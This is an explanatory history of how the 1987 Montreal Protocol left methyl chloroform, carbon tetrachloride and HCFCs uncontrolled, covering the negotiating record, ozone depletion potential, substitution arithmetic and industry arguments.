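# Methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride and HCFCs as uncontrolled substitutes under the early Montreal Protocol

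## What the 1987 Protocol counted and what it left out

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Its original limits covered eight substances. Five were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), long-lived compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that industry used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, plastic foams and cleaning baths. The other three were halons, bromine compounds that put out fires. The negotiators left out methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride, two solvents that also destroy ozone. They also left out the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), CFC-like compounds that chemical companies planned to sell in place of CFCs. The parties brought all of these under control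 at meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992.

Until then, a country could lower the figure it reported under the treaty by switching from a listed substance to an unlisted one, even if the ozone layer benefited less than the figure implied or not at all. The same problem can arise whenever an agreement limits a measured quantity as a proxy for a harm, as in recent proposals to limit the computation used to train AI models.

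### How a chemical released at ground level destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly ten to fifteen kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The *Synthesis Report* (1989) of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) combined the findings of four expert panels and estimated that non-melanoma skin cancer would rise by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent of ozone lost.

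Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then gives it to a free oxygen atom. This leaves the chlorine unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction binds it in a less reactive compound. Bromine goes through similar cycles and destroys far more ozone per atom.

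Chlorine has to reach the stratosphere before it can damage the ozone layer, and how much of a compound's chlorine gets there depends mostly on whether the compound contains hydrogen. In the lower atmosphere, hydroxyl radicals (short-lived fragments of water molecules) attack compounds that contain hydrogen. CFCs have no hydrogen, so they drift upward intact until strong ultraviolet light in the stratosphere splits them and frees their chlorine. Methyl chloroform and the HCFCs contain hydrogen, so most of what escapes into the air breaks down before reaching the stratosphere. Carbon tetrachloride, which is one carbon atom bonded to four chlorine atoms, has no hydrogen and reaches the stratosphere much as CFCs do.

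### Ozone depletion potential

A treaty covering several chemicals needs a way to compare them. In April 1987 the scientists advising the negotiators named three factors that determine how much ozone a compound destroys: how fast it enters the atmosphere, how fast the lower atmosphere removes it, and how efficiently it destroys ozone once in the stratosphere. In conclusions included in UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on that month's session, they combined the second and third factors into one number, the ozone depletion potential (ODP). A substance's ODP is the ozone loss caused by a kilogram of it, relative to that caused by a kilogram of CFC-11. Governments account for the first factor by multiplying tonnes of the substance by its ODP, which gives a total in ODP tonnes.

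For a compound that carries chlorine but no bromine, and that gives up its chlorine in the stratosphere about as readily as CFC-11 does, a rough formula is:

ODP ≈ (chlorine per kilogram ÷ chlorine per kilogram of CFC-11) × (atmospheric lifetime ÷ lifetime of CFC-11)

The formula scores methyl chloroform at about an eighth of CFC-11, almost entirely because methyl chloroform has a shorter atmospheric lifetime. It is about 80 per cent chlorine by mass, slightly more than CFC-11 at 77 per cent, so the two would score almost the same on chlorine content alone. But methyl chloroform lasts 6.3 years in the atmosphere, according to UNEP's 1989 estimate, while CFC-11 lasts about fifty. With lifetime included, the formula gives methyl chloroform a value of roughly 0.13, which is within UNEP's range of 0.10 to 0.16.

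ODP measures the total damage a substance does while it stays in the air, but doesn't show when that damage happens. A kilogram of methyl chloroform does its damage within about a decade, compared with a century for CFC-11. UNEP's panels could therefore give methyl chloroform a low ODP and still find that, at the volumes then in use, it was contributing about as much to current ozone loss as CFC-11.

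### The list, the formula and the limits

The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities in 1988, limits "controlled substances", meaning those listed in its Annex A. The annex has two groups, CFCs and halons. The ODPs below are the working values from 1987, except the one for carbon tetrachloride, which is UNEP's 1989 estimate.

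| Substance | ODP | Position in the 1987 Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | Group I |
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | Group I |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | Group I |
| CFC-114 | 1.0 | Group I |
| CFC-115 | 0.6 | Group I |
| Halon-1211 | 3 | Group II |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | Group II |
| Halon-2402 | not yet settled | Group II |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.0–1.2 | Not listed |
| Methyl chloroform | 0.1 | Not listed |
| HCFC-22 | 0.05 | Not listed |

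Each party works out a "calculated level" for each group by multiplying the mass of every substance in the group by its ODP and adding the results:

Calculated level of a group = Σ (mass of substance × its ODP)

Under the Protocol, each country calculates its production, imports and exports separately. Its consumption is then production plus imports minus exports. The term "consumption" is slightly misleading, because the figure is based on what enters and leaves the national supply, and nobody measures what factories and households use or release. Substances already inside a finished product do not count, so exporting a refrigerator that contains CFC-12 changes neither country's figures.

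The Protocol set a ceiling on the combined total for each group of substances, so each party could choose where to cut within a group. A government could make the whole CFC reduction in aerosols and spare its electronics firms, which cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113. It could not offset an increase in halons by cutting CFCs, because the two were in separate groups.

The Protocol capped CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, at 80 per cent of that level from July 1993, and at 50 per cent from July 1998. The parties could cancel the 1998 cut only by a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of their combined CFC consumption. Halon consumption was capped at its 1986 level from 1992, with no cuts scheduled. Production limits followed the same schedule but allowed an extra 10 per cent of the 1986 level, rising to 15 per cent with the 1998 cut, to supply developing countries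 and let producers consolidate their plants. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person, known as the Article 5 parties, could delay compliance by ten years.

The 1987 text defined production as the amount made minus the amount destroyed by approved methods. It did not subtract feedstock, meaning a substance that a factory uses up in making another chemical. CFC-11 and CFC-12 plants used carbon tetrachloride as feedstock. If the negotiators had listed it under that definition, the tonnes that went into those plants would have counted once as carbon tetrachloride and again as CFCs. The consolidated text with amendments up to 2018, which the NUS Centre for International Law publishes as *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, does subtract feedstock.

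### Reasons on record for the omissions

The negotiators knew about the unlisted substances, although some later accounts wrongly present methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride as ozone depleters that came to light after Montreal. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that the scientific group at the Vienna session of February 1987 ranked the chemicals that posed the greatest threat to ozone. CFC-12, CFC-11, CFC-113 and the halons came first, followed by methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride and CFC-22 (now called HCFC-22). CFC-114 and CFC-115 came last, yet the final treaty covered them and omitted the three substances ranked just above them.

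A dispute over the negotiators' mandate partly explains the omissions. UNEP's Governing Council, the body of member states that directed the organisation, had asked for a protocol on chlorofluorocarbons. At the first session, in Geneva in December 1986, many delegates insisted that they had authority to discuss only "fully halogenated" CFCs, whose molecules contain no hydrogen. An equal number replied that the purpose was to protect the ozone layer, so any substance that could harm it should be considered. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), the chairman, Winfried Lang of Austria, broke the deadlock by proposing that the group start with fully halogenated CFCs and that governments return to the question no later than the final conference.

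The definitions annexed to that report determined which substances the compromise excluded. A fully halogenated CFC had to contain carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Methyl chloroform did not qualify because it contains hydrogen and no fluorine. Carbon tetrachloride contains neither hydrogen nor fluorine, so it was a fully halogenated *halocarbon* but not a CFC. It therefore fell outside the mandate, although it destroys about as much ozone per kilogram as CFC-11.

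The mandate cannot fully explain why the solvents were left out, because halons were also outside it and were still included. When a delegate raised this objection to halons again in April 1987, UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, agreed to ask the Governing Council for authority to consider them. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), dated 15 July, still had the halon freeze in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and offered as an alternative a resolution deferring the matter. Delegations that wanted halons on the list worked around the mandate, but the record of the April session shows no comparable request for the solvents.

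A second reason was scientific. The scientists warned in April that a protocol which let industry replace CFC-11 and CFC-12 with CFC-114 or CFC-115 would not protect ozone, since those compounds also have high ODPs and long lives. They advised treating all the very long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals as one group. This explains why CFC-114 and CFC-115 were on the list despite their tiny production. According to the same passage of UNEP's April report, CFC-22 and several other compounds with low ODPs, some of which no company yet made in commercial quantities, had "significant value as substitutes". The record therefore contains a positive argument for leaving the HCFCs uncontrolled.

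That argument fits methyl chloroform only loosely. Its ODP was low, but it was already used in higher tonnage than any single CFC. The argument does not fit carbon tetrachloride at all. The scientists had advised regulating long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals together, and carbon tetrachloride is one of them, so it belonged on the list. Their April table of ozone-depleting substances omits it without comment, two months after the February group had placed it sixth.

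Several delegations also wanted a short list to speed up agreement. Egypt's representative said in February that trying to regulate other substances at the same time should not delay an agreement on CFCs. Japan favoured immediate rules for CFC-11 and CFC-12, with other substances to follow after scientific review. A lack of reliable data was another obstacle. The European Economic Community had said in December that it would consider additional substances if reliable economic figures were available for them, and in February the group found carbon tetrachloride's contribution "difficult to assess".

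Other delegations wanted the treaty to cover more substances. Some experts named methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride as candidates for the first round of controls. Canada proposed three schedules, one for substances to be regulated immediately, one for substances whose impact needed measuring, and one for substances under review. A chemical would move into the first schedule once its production and use passed 2 per cent of a global emission limit. At the same session, the group heard that methyl chloroform accounted for 6.7 per cent of ozone depletion, calculated as production times ODP, and that carbon tetrachloride probably exceeded 2 per cent. Under Canada's rule, both would have qualified for immediate control. UNEP reported that many experts found merit in the proposal, and in December the scientific group had already recommended attaching a list of future candidates to show industry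 where controls were heading. The final treaty includes neither the schedules nor the list, only a clause that lets the parties add substances later.

Explanations from after 1987 need more care. An American official who negotiated the control article recalled, in an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), that the eight chemicals "were picked for the initial negotiations". This simplifies what happened, since the July draft still listed only seven substances and did not include halon-2402. In 1989 Virginia Bottomley, a British environment minister, told Parliament, as recorded in Hansard, that methyl chloroform was much less damaging than the CFCs but that world production of it exceeded that of any single CFC. Her answer explains the trade-off clearly, but it is a judgement from two years later, when ministers were already considering new controls.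 Negotiators may well have left out carbon tetrachloride because most of it went into CFC plants, so a cap on CFCs would reduce its production too. That explanation is an inference, whereas the mandate dispute and the lack of data are on record.

### What the count misses when use moves off the list

If a country's electronics industry stops using 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 a year, the country's calculated level falls by 800 ODP tonnes, because CFC-113 has an ODP of 0.8. The change in actual ozone damage depends on what the industry uses instead. The table assumes that one tonne of the new solvent replaces one tonne of the old, that all of it eventually escapes into the air, and that carbon tetrachloride has an ODP of 1.1.

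| Replacement for 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 | Change in the treaty's count (ODP tonnes) | True change (ODP tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning with water | −800 | −800 |
| Methyl chloroform | −800 | −700 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | −800 | +300 |
| CFC-11 (listed) | +200 | +200 |

The 1987 Protocol counted only the substances on its control list. When users switched from one listed substance to another, such as CFC-11, the count included the replacement and so reflected the actual change in ozone-depleting consumption. But a switch to an unlisted substitute lowered the count by the same amount whether the substitute was water, which does not deplete ozone, or methyl chloroform or carbon tetrachloride, which do.

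The reported saving overstates the true saving far more for carbon tetrachloride than for methyl chloroform. If the industry needs *r* tonnes of the new solvent to replace each tonne of CFC-113, the true saving is the reported saving multiplied by (1 − *r* × new ODP ÷ 0.8). The benefit disappears when each tonne of CFC-113 is replaced by eight tonnes of methyl chloroform or by only about 0.73 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride. Above these amounts, the switch does more damage to the ozone layer than continued use of CFC-113 would have done.

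In chemical policy, regrettable substitution means replacing a harmful substance with another that proves harmful in the same or a different way. Switching from CFC-113 to carbon tetrachloride would qualify on both grounds, since carbon tetrachloride destroys more ozone and is toxic enough that many countries had already ended most of its direct uses by 1989. Methyl chloroform is harder to judge because switching to it keeps seven-eighths of the ozone benefit. Whether to regret that switch depends on what else the firms could have done. UNEP reported in 1989 that they had many other ways to replace CFC-113, including water-based cleaning, solvents made from plant oils, and manufacturing processes that needed no cleaning step.

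Unlisted substances can cause harm even when no one has switched to them from CFCs. Industry already used methyl chloroform on a vast scale in 1985, before any limit existed, and those emissions would have continued even if no firm had given up CFC-113. They reflect a gap in coverage that existed from the Protocol's first day. A switch caused by the Protocol consists only of the additional use that would not have occurred without limits on CFCs, so measuring it requires an estimate of how much of the substance industry would have bought anyway. Listing the substance closes a gap in coverage. Addressing a switch also requires anticipating which substances users will turn to next, as the negotiators did with CFC-114 and CFC-115.

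## Methyl chloroform, the high-volume solvent left off the list

Methyl chloroform is a clear liquid that dissolves grease and evaporates quickly, and industry used it mainly to clean metal. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Locating and Estimating Air Emissions from Sources of Methyl Chloroform* (1994) gives a breakdown of American use dating from January 1992. Metal cleaning accounted for 49 per cent, aerosols for 12, adhesives for 10, coatings and inks for 7, textiles for 4 and electronics for 3. Another 10 per cent went to chemical plants as feedstock, partly to make two HCFCs. Some household products also contained the solvent. A reference chapter on the chemical, *Production, Import/Export, Use, and Disposal*, describes a survey in which Sack and colleagues (1992) found it in 216 of 1,159 common products chosen as likely to contain solvents. Spot removers, suede protectors and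 typewriter correction fluid could all contain it.

Factories cleaned metal with methyl chloroform in two ways. In cold cleaning, workers dipped parts in the liquid or sprayed them with it at around room temperature. In vapour degreasing, a machine boiled the solvent and the parts hung in the vapour, which condensed on the metal and carried the oil away as it ran off. Either way, the solvent eventually escaped into the air, so emissions were close to production, apart from the share that chemical plants consumed.

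Methyl chloroform could replace CFC-113 because the two had many of the same uses. Companies used both in vapour degreasers and to remove flux, the residue that soldering leaves on circuit boards. Dow Chemical's *CFCs*, a report by the largest producer of methyl chloroform, treated them together as metal-cleaning solvents and described how hard companies found it to replace both at once. However, CFC-113 went mostly to electronics firms, according to UNEP, while methyl chloroform went mostly to metalworking shops.

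### How methyl chloroform replaced earlier solvents

Methyl chloroform had replaced two other solvents before anyone considered it as a replacement for CFC-113. It first succeeded commercially as a less toxic alternative to carbon tetrachloride for cleaning metal at room temperature. Air-pollution rules then led users to switch to it from the second solvent, and the evidence for that switch is much better than any evidence of a switch after 1987.

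In 1966 Los Angeles adopted Rule 66, an anti-smog ordinance that limited emissions of solvents that react in sunlight to form ozone near the ground, where it harms the lungs. At an EPA conference in February 1979, Louis Schlossberg of Detrex Chemical Industries, a Detroit supplier of solvents and degreasing machines, said that the rule and its many imitators elsewhere limited a plant to 40 pounds (18 kilograms) of emissions a day (EPA, *Proceedings of the Conference on Methyl Chloroform and Other Halocarbon Pollutants*, 1980). He said that companies invariably changed to an exempt solvent instead of trying to meet the limit.

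They gave up trichloroethylene, which had once supplied about 95 per cent of the vapour degreasing market. It breaks down in the lower atmosphere within about 8 to 12 hours, fast enough to contribute to smog. Methyl chloroform reacts so slowly that it adds almost nothing to smog. It also dissolved the same dirt, worked in the same machines with minor adjustments, and cost only a few cents a pound more. American output of trichloroethylene fell from 219,000 tonnes in 1966 to 132,000 in 1977, while output of methyl chloroform rose from 110,000 tonnes to 271,000. These figures are consistent with Schlossberg's account, although the switch cannot explain the whole rise in methyl chloroform, which was nearly twice as large as the fall in trichloroethylene.

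Methyl chloroform was exempted because it reacts slowly, but this also gave some of it time to reach the stratosphere. Regulators had limited solvents that formed ozone at ground level, and users had switched to one that helped deplete ozone in the stratosphere. Schlossberg wanted EPA to stop this shift before it went further. He argued that if the agency controlled trichloroethylene and continued to exempt methyl chloroform, users might also switch the roughly 136,000 tonnes of trichloroethylene use that remained in the United States.

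### What scientists and regulators knew by 1979

EPA's organisers chose methyl chloroform as the conference's main subject because production was rising quickly and estimates of how long the chemical lasted in the air ranged from about one year to fifteen. F. Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists who had first warned in 1974 that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, compared the amount in the air with Dow's emission figures and estimated that the chemical lasted about six years. He got a similar answer by comparing concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres.

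Rowland told the conference that 15 to 20 per cent of the methyl chloroform released would break down in the stratosphere if its lifetime was between six and ten years. He estimated its effect per tonne at a tenth to a fifth that of the CFCs. UNEP's 1989 estimate of its ODP falls within that range. The scientific basis for listing the solvent had therefore been published seven years before the Montreal conference, although with wide margins of error.

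American regulators had also seen the policy problem. Robert Kellam of EPA explained that the agency advised states to exempt only four substances from their smog controls, including methyl chloroform and CFC-113. EPA was considering removing both from that list. Kellam acknowledged that it would be odd for states to control methyl chloroform under a smog rule when it contributed almost nothing to smog. But leaving it on the list would endorse unlimited substitution while questions about stratospheric ozone and human health remained open. As a temporary compromise, EPA had issued a memorandum the previous August, telling its regional offices not to reject state plans that exempted methyl chloroform but asking states to avoid encouraging its use.

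One participant, a Dr Klauder, thought that even removing the exemption would be too narrow. He recalled that American officials had first planned to restrict only CFC-11 and CFC-12 in aerosols, until they realised manufacturers could switch to CFC-113 or CFC-114. He warned that controlling a handful of solvents could likewise leave EPA with a new set of chlorinated and brominated replacements to deal with five years later. He proposed placing all such compounds on a single scale of reactivity. The most reactive cause smog near the ground, the least reactive damage the stratosphere, and those in between may do both. On that view, regulators should first decide how much chlorine and bromine the stratosphere could tolerate, and then control the whole class.

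Ferial Bishop of EPA reported that the interagency group working on CFC rules had discussed other chemicals but was still concentrating on CFCs, because it had too few facts about the others to justify regulating them.

### How a low ODP and a large tonnage combine

By 1989 Western Europe, the United States and Japan together produced 717,000 tonnes of methyl chloroform a year, or about 72,000 ODP tonnes at an ODP of 0.1. UNEP put solvent use of CFC-113 at about 16 per cent of world consumption of the listed CFCs. UNFCCC's table *CFC-113 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) lists sales of 197,000 tonnes in 1986, almost all for short-lived uses such as cleaning. These figures imply that the world consumed roughly 1.2 million tonnes of listed CFCs a year, or slightly less in ODP tonnes. Methyl chloroform therefore added about 6 per cent to the CFC total in ODP tonnes, the treaty's own measure.

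Its share of the damage under way at the time was larger, close to that of CFC-11 by UNEP's estimate, because it acts so quickly. EPA later attributed to it 16 per cent of the chlorine from human sources then in the stratosphere. A simple model shows the size of this effect. If industry emits the same amount every year, the gas builds up until losses match emissions, and the share of that final level reached after *t* years is:

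Share of final level = 1 − e^(−t ÷ lifetime)

After twenty years of steady emissions, methyl chloroform, with a lifetime of 6.3 years, reaches 96 per cent of its final level, while CFC-11, with a lifetime of about fifty years, reaches only 33 per cent. If methyl chloroform has an ODP of 0.13, a tonne emitted each year for twenty years would cause about 0.13 × 0.96 ÷ 0.33, or 0.38, times as much current ozone loss as a tonne of CFC-11 emitted each year. If industry also emitted twice as many tonnes of methyl chloroform, it would cause about three-quarters as much current loss as CFC-11. This simplified case ignores how emissions of each gas actually grew, but it shows how a substance with an ODP of about a tenth could come close to CFC-11 in current ozone loss.

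### Testing for a shift after 1987

In June 1990 Eric Forth, a British trade minister, gave Parliament production figures for methyl chloroform in the three main industrial regions, according to Hansard. The table lists them alongside EPA's figures for the United States and sales of CFC-113, all in thousands of tonnes. American demand is output plus imports minus exports, except for 1990 and 1992, for which the figures are trade estimates.

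| Year | Methyl chloroform output, W. Europe, US and Japan | Methyl chloroform output, US | Methyl chloroform demand, US | CFC-113 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 588 | 268 | 256 | 187 |
| 1986 | 609 | 296 | 262 | 197 |
| 1987 | 627 | 315 | 273 | 226 |
| 1988 | 678 | 329 | 296 | 247 |
| 1989 | 717 | 356 | 312 | 251 |
| 1990 | – | 365 | 293 | 175 |
| 1991 | – | 295 | – | 148 |
| 1992 | – | 273 (forecast) | 282 | 108 |

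Output in the three regions grew by about 3 per cent a year before the treaty, then by 8 per cent in 1988 and 6 per cent in 1989. American output did not accelerate in the same way, because a surge in exports had already raised it in 1986 and 1987. But American demand grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1985 to 1987 and by about 7 per cent a year over the next two years.

If production in the three regions had kept growing at its 1985–87 rate, it would have reached about 647,000 tonnes in 1988 and 669,000 in 1989. Actual production was 31,000 tonnes higher in 1988 and 48,000 higher in 1989, a total excess of 79,000 tonnes. At an ODP of 0.1, the excess is about 7,900 ODP tonnes, roughly 0.3 per cent of the CFCs consumed over the same two years.

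Two years of growth make a weak baseline, so a harsher test is to assume that output would not have grown at all after 1987 without the Protocol. The excess then rises to 141,000 tonnes, or 14,100 ODP tonnes. Even at 0.16, the top of UNEP's ODP range, the excess is only about 1 per cent of CFC consumption.

It is less clear whether the Protocol caused any of the excess. It did not restrict CFC consumption until the freeze began in July 1989. Firms may have switched earlier because they expected shortages, but general growth in demand for solvents explains the 1988 figures at least as well. Sales of CFC-113 rose by 10 per cent that year, when a wholesale switch away from CFC-113 would have reduced them.

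The 1989 figures fit a switch from CFC-113 somewhat better. CFC-113 sales grew by less than 2 per cent while methyl chloroform grew by 6 per cent, so some firms may have chosen methyl chloroform for new production lines that would otherwise have used CFC-113. This is an inference from totals, because neither Forth's figures nor the CFC-113 sales identify the buyers, and Forth gave no reason for the growth.

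The following year offers a better test, because American tax law then gave firms a direct reason to switch. In 1989 Congress taxed eight ozone-depleting chemicals, the same number as the Protocol listed. ILSR, an American policy institute, puts the rate for CFCs at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and 1991, about twice their price then. The tax was proportional to ODP, so CFC-113 would have been taxed at about $1.10 a pound. Methyl chloroform was untaxed until 1 January 1991, when a tax of 13.7 cents a pound took effect, a tenth of the CFC rate. According to Treasury regulations reprinted by Tax Notes, a 1990 act added chemicals to the taxed list. ILSR dates the wider tax to 1992, which is too late for methyl chloroform if EPA's date is right.

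Methyl chloroform was therefore untaxed throughout 1990, while its competitor, CFC-113, was heavily taxed. CFC-113 sales fell by 77,000 tonnes that year, or 30 per cent, but American output of methyl chloroform rose by only 9,000 tonnes, or less than 3 per cent. EPA's table shows lower American demand than in 1989, although its output figure plus imports minus exports is close to the 1989 level. The CFC-113 figures cover more than the United States, so the two changes cannot be compared tonne for tonne. Still, most users who gave up CFC-113 evidently switched to something other than methyl chloroform. This fits the share recorded in January 1992, when electronics still took only 3 per cent of American methyl chloroform even though CFC-113 sales had fallen 41 per cent from their peak.

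The result might have been different if firms had expected the solvent to stay unlisted, but by 1990 they had good reason to expect controls. UNEP's panels had already called for a phase-out, the parties agreed to one in London that June, and Congress adopted its own in November. Some companies were also moving away from methyl chloroform. According to EPA, an Eveready plant in North Carolina cut its use or emissions by 90 per cent from the 1988 level in 1990, and Boeing planned a 20 per cent company-wide reduction for 1992. The low rate of switching in 1990 therefore shows how firms behaved when controls were imminent, and is weaker evidence of what they would have done if the solvent had stayed unlisted.

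On either baseline, existing use of methyl chloroform contributed far more to ozone loss than any switch to it. The three regions produced almost 1.4 million tonnes in 1988 and 1989 combined, and about 94 per cent of that was in line with the earlier trend. Nearly all the ozone loss that the treaty failed to limit in this case came from firms continuing their existing use.

These estimates rest on data that governments had no treaty right to demand. Britain's two producers of controlled substances sent their figures to the European Commission and to ministries, but the methyl chloroform series came from industry, and Forth said that his department had no data on HCFCs. In 1989, UNEP's panels recommended that countries report unlisted chlorine compounds on much the same terms as listed ones. McCulloch and Midgley (2001) later compiled a complete production series from 1951, partly from audited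 company figures, in *The history of methyl chloroform emissions*, but the concentrations they calculated still differed significantly from those measured in the air.

### The producers' case against control

Dow Chemical, which made about half of the world's methyl chloroform, defended the solvent at the 1979 conference. W. Brock Neely and G. Agin of Dow estimated that constant emissions at about the 1978 rate would send between 21,000 and 47,000 tonnes of chlorine into the stratosphere each year, compared with 500,000 tonnes from CFC-11 and CFC-12. At 6 per cent annual growth, methyl chloroform would take roughly 38 to 55 years to match the CFCs. If a problem appeared, they argued, the solvent's short lifetime would act as a "safety valve", because its concentration would halve every 2 to 4.5 years once emissions stopped. Dow concluded that methyl chloroform belonged very low on any list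 of environmental priorities.

The chemistry behind this argument was broadly right, but Neely and Agin compared the levels that each gas would eventually reach under constant emissions. The CFCs were still far below those levels, so the comparison understated methyl chloroform's share of the chlorine then entering the stratosphere.

Participants at the conference disagreed about growth. Hanwant Singh, an atmospheric chemist at SRI International, pointed out that Dow's figures implied growth of about 17 per cent a year over the previous decade or so. Schlossberg added that companies had recently built or planned enough new plants to raise world capacity by 86 per cent, and doubted that they would invest so much for a market growing at 6 per cent. Dow's representative, Dr Farber, replied that the company wanted a second site in case a hurricane closed its Texas plant. Dow proved closer to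 right. It estimated world emissions at about 476,000 tonnes in 1978, and output in the three main regions was 588,000 tonnes in 1985. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest annual growth of only about 3 per cent.

Dow also argued that strict controls might push users back to the solvents methyl chloroform had displaced, which were more toxic or formed more smog. It also cited a study in which rats breathed methyl chloroform at up to five times the workplace limit without a consistent increase in tumours. Stanley Mazaleski of EPA objected that the company had exposed the animals for only twelve months and had tested no mice, which tended to be more sensitive. The evidence of a cancer risk was disputed, and EPA's assessment group called it only "suggestive", so it was reasonable in 1979 to fear a bad replacement.

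Schlossberg answered that regulators did not have to choose between solvents, because they could require the same emission controls for all the main chlorinated degreasing solvents. Just keeping a lid on an open-top machine would reduce its losses by 25 to 30 per cent. Detrex had an interest in this proposal because it sold five competing solvents and the machines that used them. Schlossberg said openly that he feared for the whole degreasing process if methyl chloroform became the only unrestricted option and was then controlled too. By 1989 the argument based on alternatives had weakened further. UNEP's panels found that substitutes existed in each of methyl chloroform's three main uses, and that cuts of 90 to 95 per cent appeared feasible, provided the substitutes proved environmentally acceptable and reached the market worldwide.

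The argument then moved to Congress and the press. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, nicknamed the solvent "Public Enemy Number 1,1,1", after its chemical name, 1,1,1-trichloroethane. At congressional hearings and in meetings with reporters, Dow stressed the product's safety record, wide use and export potential, according to a case study published by EPA (2017). None of these points contradicted the finding that methyl chloroform was already a major source of stratospheric chlorine. Dow had offered the solvent's short lifetime as a reason to wait, but it had also become a reason to act, because ending methyl chloroform emissions would reduce chlorine much sooner than ending CFC emissions.

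## Carbon tetrachloride, a raw material with uncounted direct uses

Carbon tetrachloride is a heavy, colourless liquid that does not burn and dissolves most oils and greases. Some firms still bought it as a solvent in 1987, although methyl chloroform had taken over much of the metal-cleaning trade. UNEP's *April 1997 Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (1997) estimated that about 95 per cent of production went to chemical plants that turned it into CFC-11 and CFC-12. The Montreal Protocol counted that share once it had become CFCs but did not count the rest, although a tonne of carbon tetrachloride does at least as much damage to ozone as a tonne of CFC-11.

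### From carbon tetrachloride to CFCs

A CFC plant reacts carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces one or two of the four chlorine atoms with fluorine:

CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F (CFC-11) + HCl

CCl₄ + 2HF → CCl₂F₂ (CFC-12) + 2HCl

According to UNEP, plants used an average of 1.14 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride to make a tonne of CFC-11 and 1.30 tonnes to make a tonne of CFC-12. The reactions require only 1.12 and 1.27 tonnes, so about 2 per cent of the carbon tetrachloride did not become the intended CFC. Some became by-products and some may have leaked, but it is not possible to work out how much of each from these averages, which UNEP offered only as guidance.

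The table follows 1,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride through this chain. It assumes that the producer sells 950 tonnes to a CFC-12 plant and 50 tonnes to other users, that everything eventually escapes into the air, and that carbon tetrachloride has an ODP of 1.1.

| What happens to the carbon tetrachloride | Tonnes | ODP tonnes released | In the 1987 count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes CFC-12 (731 tonnes of it) | 930 | 731 | Yes, as CFC-12 |
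| Enters the plant but does not become CFC-12 | 20 | Up to 22 | No |
| Goes to direct users | 50 | 55 | No |

Leaks during manufacture, storage and transport would add to the uncounted amount. Physics World's *What’s going on with carbon tetrachloride* describes more recent work by Liang and colleagues, who estimated losses during production alone at up to 15,000 tonnes a year.

These losses went uncounted because the treaty measured production and trade rather than emissions. That worked for CFCs, since most of what a plant made would eventually escape. But carbon tetrachloride was counted only if it was converted into CFCs.

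If a country then halved its output of CFC-12, as the Protocol required for CFCs as a group from 1998, the counted figure in the table would fall to about 365 ODP tonnes. Losses at the CFC plant would probably halve too, but the 55 ODP tonnes from direct users would stay the same. Even the cut in feedstock was not guaranteed, because each government could choose which CFCs to reduce. Manufacturers made CFC-113 from a different raw material, so giving it up to meet part of the limit would not have reduced a country's need for carbon tetrachloride.

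### Why CFC limits seemed to be enough

The closest evidence that this indirect effect kept carbon tetrachloride off the list comes from Washington, just before the parties to the Protocol first met in Helsinki in May 1989. EPA had based American policy on a 1988 report that acknowledged how strongly carbon tetrachloride depletes ozone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Warned of ‘Hole’ in Its Ozone Policy*, that report apparently assumed that phasing out CFCs would solve the problem. This is a newspaper's interpretation of one government's thinking after the treaty was signed, so it makes the explanation more plausible but does not show that negotiators in Montreal reasoned the same way.

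The assumption also fit a complete phase-out of CFCs better than the 1987 treaty, which only halved them. Even with a phase-out, it held only if hardly anyone used carbon tetrachloride for anything else. Environmental groups disputed this, citing World Meteorological Organization studies that showed widespread use as a solvent. Senior EPA officials conceded that further use could do harm. Eileen Claussen, who directed the agency's atmospheric programmes, said she would present data in Helsinki showing that governments had to regulate the chemical.

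Listing carbon tetrachloride also required a way to avoid counting feedstock twice. UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) records that several delegations at talks in Nairobi in August and September 1989 proposed ending production by 1995 or 2000, except for feedstock. That exemption solves the double counting, but regulators then have to know which tonnes a factory converted into other chemicals and which it sold as carbon tetrachloride. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1992), which contains the American rules for the newly listed chemical, set up a separate procedure for feedstock and required the companies that converted it to keep records and report to the agency.

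### Direct use in 1989

UNEP's reports list many direct uses of carbon tetrachloride. Farmers and grain merchants fumigated stored grain with it, and vets used it to treat sheep for liver fluke. Others used it to clean metal and textiles, fill fire extinguishers, or extract caffeine and palm oil. Chemical manufacturers also used it as a process agent, a substance that aids a reaction without becoming part of the product, because it stays inert while other chemicals react in it. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, describes one such case at Amoli Organics, which used carbon tetrachloride to make 2,6-dichlorophenol but later stopped.

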